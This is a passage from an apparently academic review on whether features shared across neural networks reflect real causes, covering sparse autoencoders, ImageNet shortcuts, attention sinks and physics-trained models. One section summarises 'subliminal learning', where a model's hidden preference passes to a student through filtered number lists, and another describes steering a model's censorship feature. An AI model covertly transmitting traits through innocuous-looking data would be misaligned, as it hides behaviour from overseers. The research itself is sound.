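reappearance probability = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95

A feature counted as stable if this value was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. On GPT-2, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

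To test how much each group matters, they then replaced the activations of one GPT-2 layer with the SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the features, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened both the predictions and the reconstruction far more.

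The groups also differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broad categories of meaning. GPT-5 could tell the groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

This is good evidence that discarding unstable features removes little of what GPT-2 uses for prediction. It is weaker evidence that any particular unstable feature is unimportant, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group and averaged the effects, which could hide a few important features among hundreds that do almost nothing.

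### Different directions in the same plane

Features can also be unstable because an SAE has several equally good ways to describe the same thing. Suppose a language model arranges the twelve months in a circle, 30° apart, within a two-dimensional plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three features pointing at January, May and September, while another might use March, July and November. Each feature in the first SAE is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the second, which gives a cosine of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the features match, although both SAEs describe the same plane.

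This could explain why GPT-2's unstable features span much the same subspace from run to run. To test the idea, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, though, as they acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

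Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, as these examples might suggest, because crowding leaves more room for rearrangement. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure alone can be used to identify the stable one about 82% of the time. Adding five other simple statistics raises this to 87%, so researchers can predict much of a feature's stability from a single run.

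Lim and colleagues found that matched features fire on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations near zero. Crowded features therefore seem to have genuine matches, and don't just appear stable because they always have a neighbour close enough to match. A filter based on these matches will mostly remove features that point away from everything else. Lim and colleagues suggest that these isolated features may be accidents of initialisation, but a feature for a concept with no close relatives would also be isolated.

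### How the tool's errors affect the filter

Suppose ten networks learn from the same photographs, and a researcher keeps a feature of the first network only if at least five of the other nine have a matching feature. The first network has a body-shape feature, and each of the others learns one with probability 0.8. If the matching tool finds every real match, the researcher keeps the feature 98% of the time. If the tool misses half of the real matches at random, it finds one in each network with probability 0.4, and the researcher keeps the feature only 27% of the time, even though the networks are the same.

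In practice, most of GPT-2's features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever, so the same features would be missed in repeated comparisons. Retraining the SAE on the first network before looking at any others is a sensible precaution. If a feature doesn't reappear even there, its absence from the other nine is very little evidence that only the first network has it.

Comparing features across models is also difficult because each model has its own axes. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* applied an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m model to eight others that differed only in seed. At most layers, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. After the best rotation of the activations, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of their variance, so the failure was clearly due to the axes. But the title's claim goes beyond this evidence, because random noise with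 the same mean and covariance as the original activations scored 94% to 98%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even if the individual features are not the same.

Networks trained to solve physics equations are a useful test case because the true quantities are known. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on such networks and looked for features that tracked quantities such as amplitude or the steepness of a wave. The best correlations reached 0.95, although dictionaries from different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. If this holds up, a feature can track a real physical quantity and still fail a strict matching test. However, the null baseline is too easy to beat. It shuffles the points in space and time, which destroys all smoothness, and any smooth feature will correlate better with a smooth quantity than with scrambled values.

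### What each network ignores

Some differences do belong to the networks, and we can find them without an SAE by looking for pictures that a network treats as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such pictures using the same approach as invariance-aware stitching. They adjusted random noise until one layer responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph, and called the result a model metamer. The network treats the metamer and the photograph as the same picture from that layer onwards.

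They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers they tested and with networks trained without labels. Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too. The networks may give the same answer for nearly every natural photograph, but they are insensitive to different changes in the image. The metamers that other networks recognised were mostly those people recognised, which suggests that much of the difference between networks and people is specific to individual networks.

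Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of a network's quirks, because if it had only replaced them with new ones, other networks would have found the metamers just as hard to recognise. Metamers from late layers were still much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

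These results are the best evidence in this area for discarding features that only one network has. If one network classifies an apparent noise image as an otter but people and other networks don't recognize one in it, that network has probably not learned something real about otters. However, recognition by other networks only shows agreement. As with invariance-aware stitching, two networks that share a shortcut could pass the test.

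### Signals that pass between related models

A language model can also have links between unrelated behaviours that other models lack. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a finding that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model that favours, say, owls writes lists of numbers, and researchers remove anything that refers to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers then favours owls too. In the 2025 experiments, this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and the theory behind it assumed a shared initialisation.

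*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. The link between a preference and the statistics of the numbers is essentially arbitrary, as it would be in a random network, so a student can decode the preference only if it has the same link. Two models are likely to share that link only if they started out very similar.

Later experiments show that a shared start helps but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. For small Pythia models, the results were:

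| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35 points |
| Initialisation, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four counts were well above chance. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Among the OLMo models, sharing an initialisation gave no advantage over sharing the training data. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its lists of numbers, even students that were the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

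Results for larger models are mixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), numbers written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats led a second Qwen model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama model to do so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, because the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia-160M when training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

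A link between cats and certain numbers is causal in the model because it changes what the model does, but it reflects nothing about cats. A filter meant to select causes in the world should remove the link, but a researcher trying to predict this particular model's behavior should keep it.

### Features exclusive to one language model

The same split between the two senses of "causal" appears in comparisons of commercial models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model using a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models at once. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that could each be used for only one model.

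The reserved part contained a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Changing the Qwen feature switched the model's censorship of sensitive topics on and off, and strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. Both features matter to anyone deciding whether to use these models, but a filter based on agreement between models would remove them.

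Features labelled as exclusive to one model also need checking, because the label can be wrong. On artificial data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined features that an older type of crosscoder had assigned to a chat model but not to its base model, and found that most were not specific to the chat model.

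### Real causes that the filter would remove

False rejections are the serious errors for the claim that agreement between models shows a feature is causally meaningful. A false rejection occurs when a feature tracks a cause in the world but has too few counterparts in other models to pass the agreement test. At least three situations could produce this error.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the features that fired least often were the ones with no counterpart in any other SAE, though Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicts stability much less well than crowding does. Rare features can still be causes, but average measures of importance are biased against them. Suppose one feature fires on 1% of tokens and improves the prediction by 0.05 each time, while another fires on one token in 100,000 and improves it by 5. The second is a hundred times as useful when it fires, but its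 average contribution is a tenth of the first's.

Other causal features may be too difficult for most models in the panel to learn. Suppose nine small networks identify otters only by the water, and a tenth, larger network has also learned their body shape. The water feature then has a counterpart in every network but the body shape feature has none, so the filter keeps the shortcut and removes the cause. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks are more consistent on easy features, which suggests that this could happen often. Comparing only networks of similar ability would reduce the problem, but few networks are similar enough to the most capable model of its time.

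Finally, two networks may divide the same concept differently. Suppose 300 of 10,000 photographs show otters. One network has a single otter feature, while another has separate features for otters swimming, standing and lying down, each covering 100 of the photographs. The single feature has a correlation of only 0.57 with each of the three, so it would fail a threshold of 0.7, even though the three added together reproduce it exactly. Researchers can catch such cases by counting sums of features as matches. They then need a null baseline that allows the same sums, because a weighted sum of a thousand features can match many features by chance.

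## Do models also agree on artefacts?

A filter based on agreement can also wrongly keep features that have nothing to do with causes. The evidence for this error is more direct than the evidence for false rejections. Researchers have found shared artefacts that come from the dataset, the architecture and the tools they use to study networks.

### Shortcuts in ImageNet

The otter in the river is a real case. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for shortcuts and found that water was one for the otter category. They started with a single classifier trained adversarially, which makes units easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 categories, they picked the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the category's score. People then looked at the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted,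 and judged whether the unit responded to the object or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 category-unit pairs to be spurious, and these covered 357 categories.

To find out whether other models rely on the same cues, Wang and colleagues ranked the photographs in each category by how strongly they activate its spurious units:

spuriosity of x = average over the spurious units of (activation on x − category mean) / standard deviation

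A model's "spurious gap" for a category is its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test photographs minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. If a model recognises nine of the ten wettest otters and six of the ten driest, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues measured this gap for 89 models with a wide range of architectures and training methods, nearly all of them trained on ImageNet. Every model did worse when the cues were missing, typically by 10 to 30 points. The models also tended to have large gaps for the same categories. The average correlation between two models was 0.69, so one model's gaps account for about half of the variation in another's. They concluded that reliance on shortcuts depends far more on the training data than on the architecture or training method.

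Some of this correlation could arise because dry otters might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as being partly hidden, and every model saw the same 20 photographs per category. But when Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models on photographs with the weakest cues, the gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs did not have this effect on the gap, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it. The result also suggests that the earlier layers already represented the otter's body, and that the last layer gave the water too much weight. A researcher comparing these networks could therefore find features for both the body and the water in all of them.

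The agreement may look more complete than it is. All the cues came from one network, so the comparison left out shortcuts that only other architectures use. The models that agreed least with the rest were versions of CLIP trained on captioned web pictures and not fitted to ImageNet's labels. They did better on photographs without the cues than their accuracy on photographs with the cues would predict. Much of that advantage disappeared in versions with a last layer trained on ImageNet, which supports the view that the data matter most.

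Any filter that sorts features into causal and spurious has a further problem, because the same feature can be causal for one label and spurious for another. Detecting a flower is a good reason to label a picture "daisy" but a bad reason to label it "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features in the study, 64% were legitimate evidence for some other category. For example, the metallic body of a car is a shortcut for "car wheel", but models were 54 points less accurate on the car-wheel photographs that showed the most of it, probably because they named the car instead. The number of models with a flower feature is the same whichever label we ask about, so counting them can't give the right answer for both daisies and butterflies.

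### Models trained on web data

Those results are from 2022 and mostly concern classifiers trained on a single dataset. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures. Between them, the models used 24 training datasets, the largest with 12.8 billion examples. One test, UrbanCars, uses images of a city car or a country car pasted onto a city or country background, with an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations, so a model that relies on the background or the added object scores badly.

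Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet (correlation 0.68), but model size had almost no correlation with the UrbanCars score (0.05). The amount of training data still correlated with the UrbanCars score (0.41), which fits the earlier conclusion that data matter more than the model.

Models trained on the same data can still differ greatly. Three versions of SigLIP2, which learned from the same 10 billion examples and differed only in size, scored 82%, 34% and 50% on UrbanCars. Two other models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86% and 31%. These differences may overstate how much the models' features differ. When there are only two possible answers, a slight lean towards one can sharply lower a model's worst score. Two models may also both represent the cow but give it different weights. Sarridis and colleagues didn't compare the models' features or check whether the models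 failed on the same pictures, so we can't tell from their study how often the models share a particular shortcut.

*SpurLens* (2025) compares five multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, in more detail. For each of 100 ImageNet categories, GPT-4 suggested 32 cues, and the study reports the one with the largest effect on each model. For the great white shark, this was "fish" in three models, "boat" in another and "ocean" in the fifth. For the tench, a freshwater fish, it was "reed" in two models and "net", "dock" and "fishing rod" in the others. The models therefore seem to rely on similar surroundings, though not always most on the same object. A test that requires the same top cue in each model might miss this agreement, while a looser test would count it as evidence that the surroundings are causally meaningful.

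### Traces of the camera

Models can also share shortcuts that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces correlate with what a photograph shows. In a large collection of web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because the photographer stands further away. Focal length therefore helps to predict "football", even though changing the lens wouldn't change what is being photographed.

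Stojnić and colleagues first compared models of four architectures, trained on either the smaller or the larger version of ImageNet. A simple classifier could detect the traces in every model's representations. For each architecture, the traces were stronger after training on the larger ImageNet, where compression settings are slightly more closely related to the labels.

That comparison leaves open whether the relation to the labels was responsible, so they then controlled that relation. They assigned each category one of 22 JPEG compression settings, applied it to a varying share of the category's photographs, and gave the rest random settings. When all the settings were random, networks trained on the photographs barely represented the settings. As the share with the assigned setting rose, the networks represented the settings more strongly and did worse on ordinary photographs. The networks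 also became better at representing resizing and camera make, which nobody had manipulated.

Captions had a similar effect. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which the relation between the topic and the camera settings was weak, normal or strong. The stronger the relation, the more the camera traces interfered with recognition.

Models with different architectures, some trained on labels and others on captions, would therefore still agree on these traces. Altering the training photographs is more effective at reducing sensitivity to them. When Stojnić and colleagues blurred photographs, changed their colours and turned some grey, the network became much less sensitive to the traces.

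### Fragile features

An adversarial example is a picture with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The same adversarial example often fools several separately trained networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained this by a kind of feature that really does predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. For a label y of +1 or −1, they define two properties of a feature f:

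- Useful: the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- Robust: the average is still positive when someone changes each picture x by the small amount δ that lowers y·f(x + δ) the most.

A feature that is useful but not robust is a fragile feature. To test whether such features are enough to recognise objects, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
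2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary classifier answers "cat". The photograph still looks like a dog to people.
3. Add the photograph to the training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these photographs, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

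| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alteration strengthened. With a fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, so a network that learned from the visible features would label real dogs as cats. The accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, must therefore come from features that people can't see.

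Different architectures also share these features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered photographs. Adversarial examples made for another network more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these photographs, as we'd expect if the networks use similar fragile features.

Fragile features predict the labels of new photographs from the same source, so they are not accidents of a training run. But they don't cause the label in the sense used for the otter photographs, because a person will still label the photograph "dog" after a tiny change reverses the feature. Adding more seeds or architectures to a panel would mostly confirm that the features are in the data.

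### Does changing the objective help?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether fragile features are still useful when the training objective changes. They used classifiers to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only robust features and one with only fragile ones. They trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by contrastive training, by filling in hidden parts of the picture, and by removing noise. Finally, they fitted a simple classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary photographs.

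Robust and fragile features seemed almost equally useful when Ilyas and colleagues trained with labels. In Li and colleagues' comparison, their scores in that setting were 0.854 and 0.823. For the worst of the four objectives, robust features scored 0.791 and fragile ones 0.307. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different objectives.

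To check whether the fragile features transferred poorly only because they came from networks trained with labels, Li and colleagues also extracted fragile features from networks trained in the other three ways. Those didn't transfer well either. This is good evidence that a panel of models with several training objectives can expose artefacts that a panel with several architectures would miss. It also fits the comparison of 162 image models, where the training task affected sharing much more than the architecture did.

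But the benefit depends on which objectives the panel includes. Networks trained on labels and networks trained on captions both learn to predict what a picture shows, and camera traces help with both tasks. The four objectives in this experiment also might not expose a visible shortcut. Water, for example, would count as a robust feature, and it would help a network both to name the animal and to fill in a hidden part of the river.

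Li and colleagues call a feature "truly useful" only if it works for every objective. That is a reasonable definition of usefulness, but a feature can meet it without being a cause in the world.

### Attention sinks

Some shared features come from the architecture and have little to do with the data. In a transformer, each layer contains several attention heads, which control how much each token takes from the tokens before it. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in ordinary language models, older ones such as BERT, models that also process images, and vision transformers. If agreement were the only test, the sink would be one of the best-supported findings in interpretability.

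The usual explanation is the softmax function, which turns a head's scores s into weights:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

The weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one simple task this makes a sink unavoidable. A network has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The first token is a fixed marker with no content. For a network with one layer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

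1. A head's output is a weighted sum of the tokens, after the same linear map has transformed each of them.
2. Suppose the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The map then has to erase that token's content.
3. At the trigger, the network needs this content for the average, but the map has erased it.
4. So an accurate network must put nearly all the weight on the first token at every position except the trigger.

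With more layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also showed that a different kind of attention, whose weights can all be zero, solves the task without a sink. In experiments, networks with softmax developed strong sinks and networks with the alternative did not, although both learned the task. Heads in real language models behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

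Experiments on full language models support this explanation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate after the attention step, so that a head can reduce its output even though its attention weights still add up to 1. The gate removed the sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

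Models can also develop the same attention sink through different mechanisms. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts of the network, but architectures that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks.

### Massive activations

Sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are values in a few units, on only a few tokens, that can be thousands of times larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same pattern in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the huge values, which persist through the middle of the network until a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds them and block 62 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations emerge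 abruptly in a single layer, and linked this to the layer's weights and its normalisation, the step that rescales activations.

Sinks and massive activations occur together in many models, but this doesn't show that they depend on each other. Sun and colleagues found that they occur together mostly because of where these models apply normalisation. With a different arrangement, the massive activations disappeared and the sinks remained. The researchers could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. In the work on gated attention, a gate at an earlier point also removed the massive activations but left the sinks.

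Sinks and massive activations can be causes in the model, because they affect what the heads pass on. They are artefacts only when treated as evidence about the world, since they reflect how transformers process text, not what the text describes. The claim under test partly avoids this problem because it concerns only features that predict an outcome equally well, and a sink predicts very little. A researcher who simply counts matches between models could still mistake sinks for evidence about the world.

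Varying the architecture would expose the sink only if the panel included architectures that don't produce one. Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in models based on Mamba or in models with gated attention. Twenty ordinary transformers from different companies would all have one.

### Agreement that comes from the test

Models can also appear to agree because researchers examined them all with the same flawed test. One experiment combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly identified the object by its texture, while people mostly identified it by its shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

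Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified several problems with this test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so networks had more of it to respond to. It also contained colours and pieces of the second object's outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

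Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. The network's main weakness was therefore its reliance on local shape. The same architecture, trained with a more modern procedure, kept 62%, so this weakness isn't a fixed property of the architecture either.

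The most important cue also depended on the kind of image. Models for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. If we compared only models for everyday photographs, they could agree on the importance of shape, but we would learn little about the other two fields.

SAEs can create a similar problem, because they find plausible features even in randomly initialised language models. If two such models process the same text, their SAEs could both contain a feature for a particular word, and the two features would activate on the same passages even though neither model had learned anything.

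## How can shared features be tested for causal meaning?

People can tell that a water feature is a shortcut for recognizing otters because they already know what makes an animal an otter. In most research, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Simulated physics is an exception because the researchers write the equations that generate the data, so they can check whether networks agree and, separately, whether they are right.

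### Planets and board games

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together form its state.

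To test whether the model had learned this state, they made 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of it, and trained a separate copy of the model further on each one. If the model organised orbits by their state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

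Vafa and colleagues also trained the model further to predict the force of gravity, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time. The search always returns some formula, however poor the predictions, so these results are better evidence that the transformer lacked a single law than that it had learned five.

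The orbit experiment used one kind of model and didn't measure agreement. A second experiment, on the board game Othello, used five architectures, including a transformer and two versions of Mamba. Each learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, and about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them further on new tasks, all five tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. The architectures had apparently converged on a coarse version of the board that was good enough for the training task but not correct. Models that relied less on the true board also did worse on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

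In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure on orbits to the input format. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. They then tested whether a linear function of its activations could recover the force or the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

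| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network mainly fits an ellipse and continues the curve, but given only two, it represents the force much more precisely. The ellipse describes the planet's path, not what causes the motion. If a passing star knocked the planet off course, the law of gravity would still hold, but the old ellipse would no longer predict the path.

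The networks with longer histories also predicted positions more accurately, so a panel chosen for accuracy would contain mostly ellipse-fitters, which could agree closely with one another. Loose matching could hide the difference altogether. An R² of 0.9 means that some direction in the activations correlates with the target at about 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.7 that some matching studies use. By that standard, both kinds of network have both features. Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results don't show whether the networks use the features they represent.

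### Do two networks learn the same theory?

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) trained networks on mechanics without fully fixing the theory they would learn. For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, a small network learned a function S of position and velocity. A final layer, shared between the systems, predicted acceleration from 172 terms built from S and its derivatives. The networks differed only in their random seeds.

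To measure agreement, they summarised the terms in each network's final layer by their main direction of variation and compared it across 50 networks. Most correlations were high, but Fu and colleagues note in an appendix that for simple systems this direction mostly matched the true acceleration. Because the networks had been trained to predict acceleration, much of the measured agreement comes from them giving the same correct answer.

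Comparing the function S is more informative. Physicists can describe a spring with a Hamiltonian, which adds kinetic and potential energy, or a Lagrangian, which subtracts one from the other. Fu and colleagues fitted

S ≈ c₁ × kinetic energy + c₂ × potential energy

and classed a network as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, and as Lagrangian otherwise. Trained on only a spring or a pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added harder systems, most became Lagrangian.

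The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions of the spring are both correct, so agreement on the Hamiltonian reflected the learner's bias. More seeds would have produced more Hamiltonians. The networks switched to the Lagrangian on harder systems because the researchers' choice of coordinates prevented a Hamiltonian from fitting those systems accurately. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the switch unsurprising. The switch therefore doesn't show that the Lagrangian is closer to nature. The theory the networks agreed on was accurate for the simple systems, but their agreement did not predict which theory would still fit the harder ones.

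### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took the positions of atoms as input and others took strings of text. The study measured agreement mainly by a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, and correctness by the error in predicting a structure's energy.

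On familiar materials, the more accurate a model was, the more closely its representation matched that of the best model, while weak models differed from one another. On large molecules unlike most of their training data, nearly all the models did poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same incomplete information. Measuring only how much information the models shared would therefore have shown the strongest agreement where they were least reliable.

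Which models agreed also depended on the inputs. On familiar materials, models resembled others trained on the same dataset, even if their architectures differed. On unfamiliar molecules, they resembled others with the same architecture, so the shared representation seems to come largely from the architecture. Comparing models with different architectures should expose this kind of artefact, but only on inputs unlike their training data.

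One family of models was accurate on small molecules but unlike the rest. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a narrow solution that won't generalise, and the family does perform worse than a leading alternative on a more varied test. But it was trained on molecules, whereas many of the other models were trained on materials, so the difference could also come from more relevant training data.

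Even the agreement on familiar materials doesn't establish causes, because the models all learned from energies calculated with approximate quantum mechanics and could all reproduce an error in the approximation. Testing for such an error would require laboratory measurements or a different method of calculation.

### Training on what environments have in common

Agreement between models lacks a change in conditions that would break a shortcut. If a researcher has data from several environments, training can favour what they have in common. The AND-like rule of Parascandolo and colleagues is one way to do this. Write gₑⱼ for the change to weight j that environment e favours, d for the number of environments, and τ for a threshold between 0 and 1. Training changes weight j only if

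|Σₑ sign(gₑⱼ)| ≥ τ·d

With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must favour moving the weight in the same direction.

The experiment used data with a built-in shortcut. Each example belonged to one of two classes, which a network could identify from the example's position on a pair of interlocking spirals. The spirals were the same in every environment but hard to learn. Other coordinates contained a simple cue to the class, which took a different form in each training environment and was random in the test data. Only the networks trained with the rule reached perfect test accuracy. Standard ways of preventing overfitting failed, and so did invariant risk minimization (IRM).

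Parascandolo and colleagues found that the rule also helped with ordinary small photographs when they treated every picture as its own environment. It stopped a network from memorising random labels but let it learn correct ones. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the network largely ignored the wrong ones and predicted the correct labels for those pictures.

To test a shared feature, a researcher could train each architecture twice on the same sources, once with the rule and once without it. If the feature disappears under the rule, it probably depended on only some of the sources. Even a feature that survives could be a shortcut. For example, a feature for water would survive if water appeared with otters in every source. Parascandolo and colleagues doubt that the rule is practical for every application.

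### Finding environments in a single dataset

Often nobody has recorded where each photograph came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, construct environments from the habits of a biased model:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training data into two groups so that the reference model's predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible in the two groups.
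3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model to perform well in both.

If the reference model recognises otters by water, this division tends to put wet otters in one group and dry otters in the other.

One test used pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with most of the training birds on the matching background. The method put most of the mismatched pictures in the same group without using background labels. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A model given the true combinations reached 84.6% on the worst-performing one.

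On the original coloured digits, where a classifier that follows shape can get at most 75% right, IRM reached 65.5% with the original environments and 68.4% with inferred ones.

The method fails when the reference model already relies on the right feature. Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels until shape predicted the label better than colour did. A model trained in the ordinary way then learned to use shape and performed well. With this model as the reference, the method divided the data by whether shape agreed with the label, and the new model learned to rely less on shape. The method can therefore identify a cue that a model relies on, but someone still has to decide whether that cue is a shortcut.

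ICP's guarantee doesn't cover the inferred groups either, because this method uses the labels to form them. The method may be most useful here for suggesting features to test. For example, if the second group consists mostly of dry otters, a researcher who looks through it will know to vary wetness next.

### Sensitivity ratios for trained models

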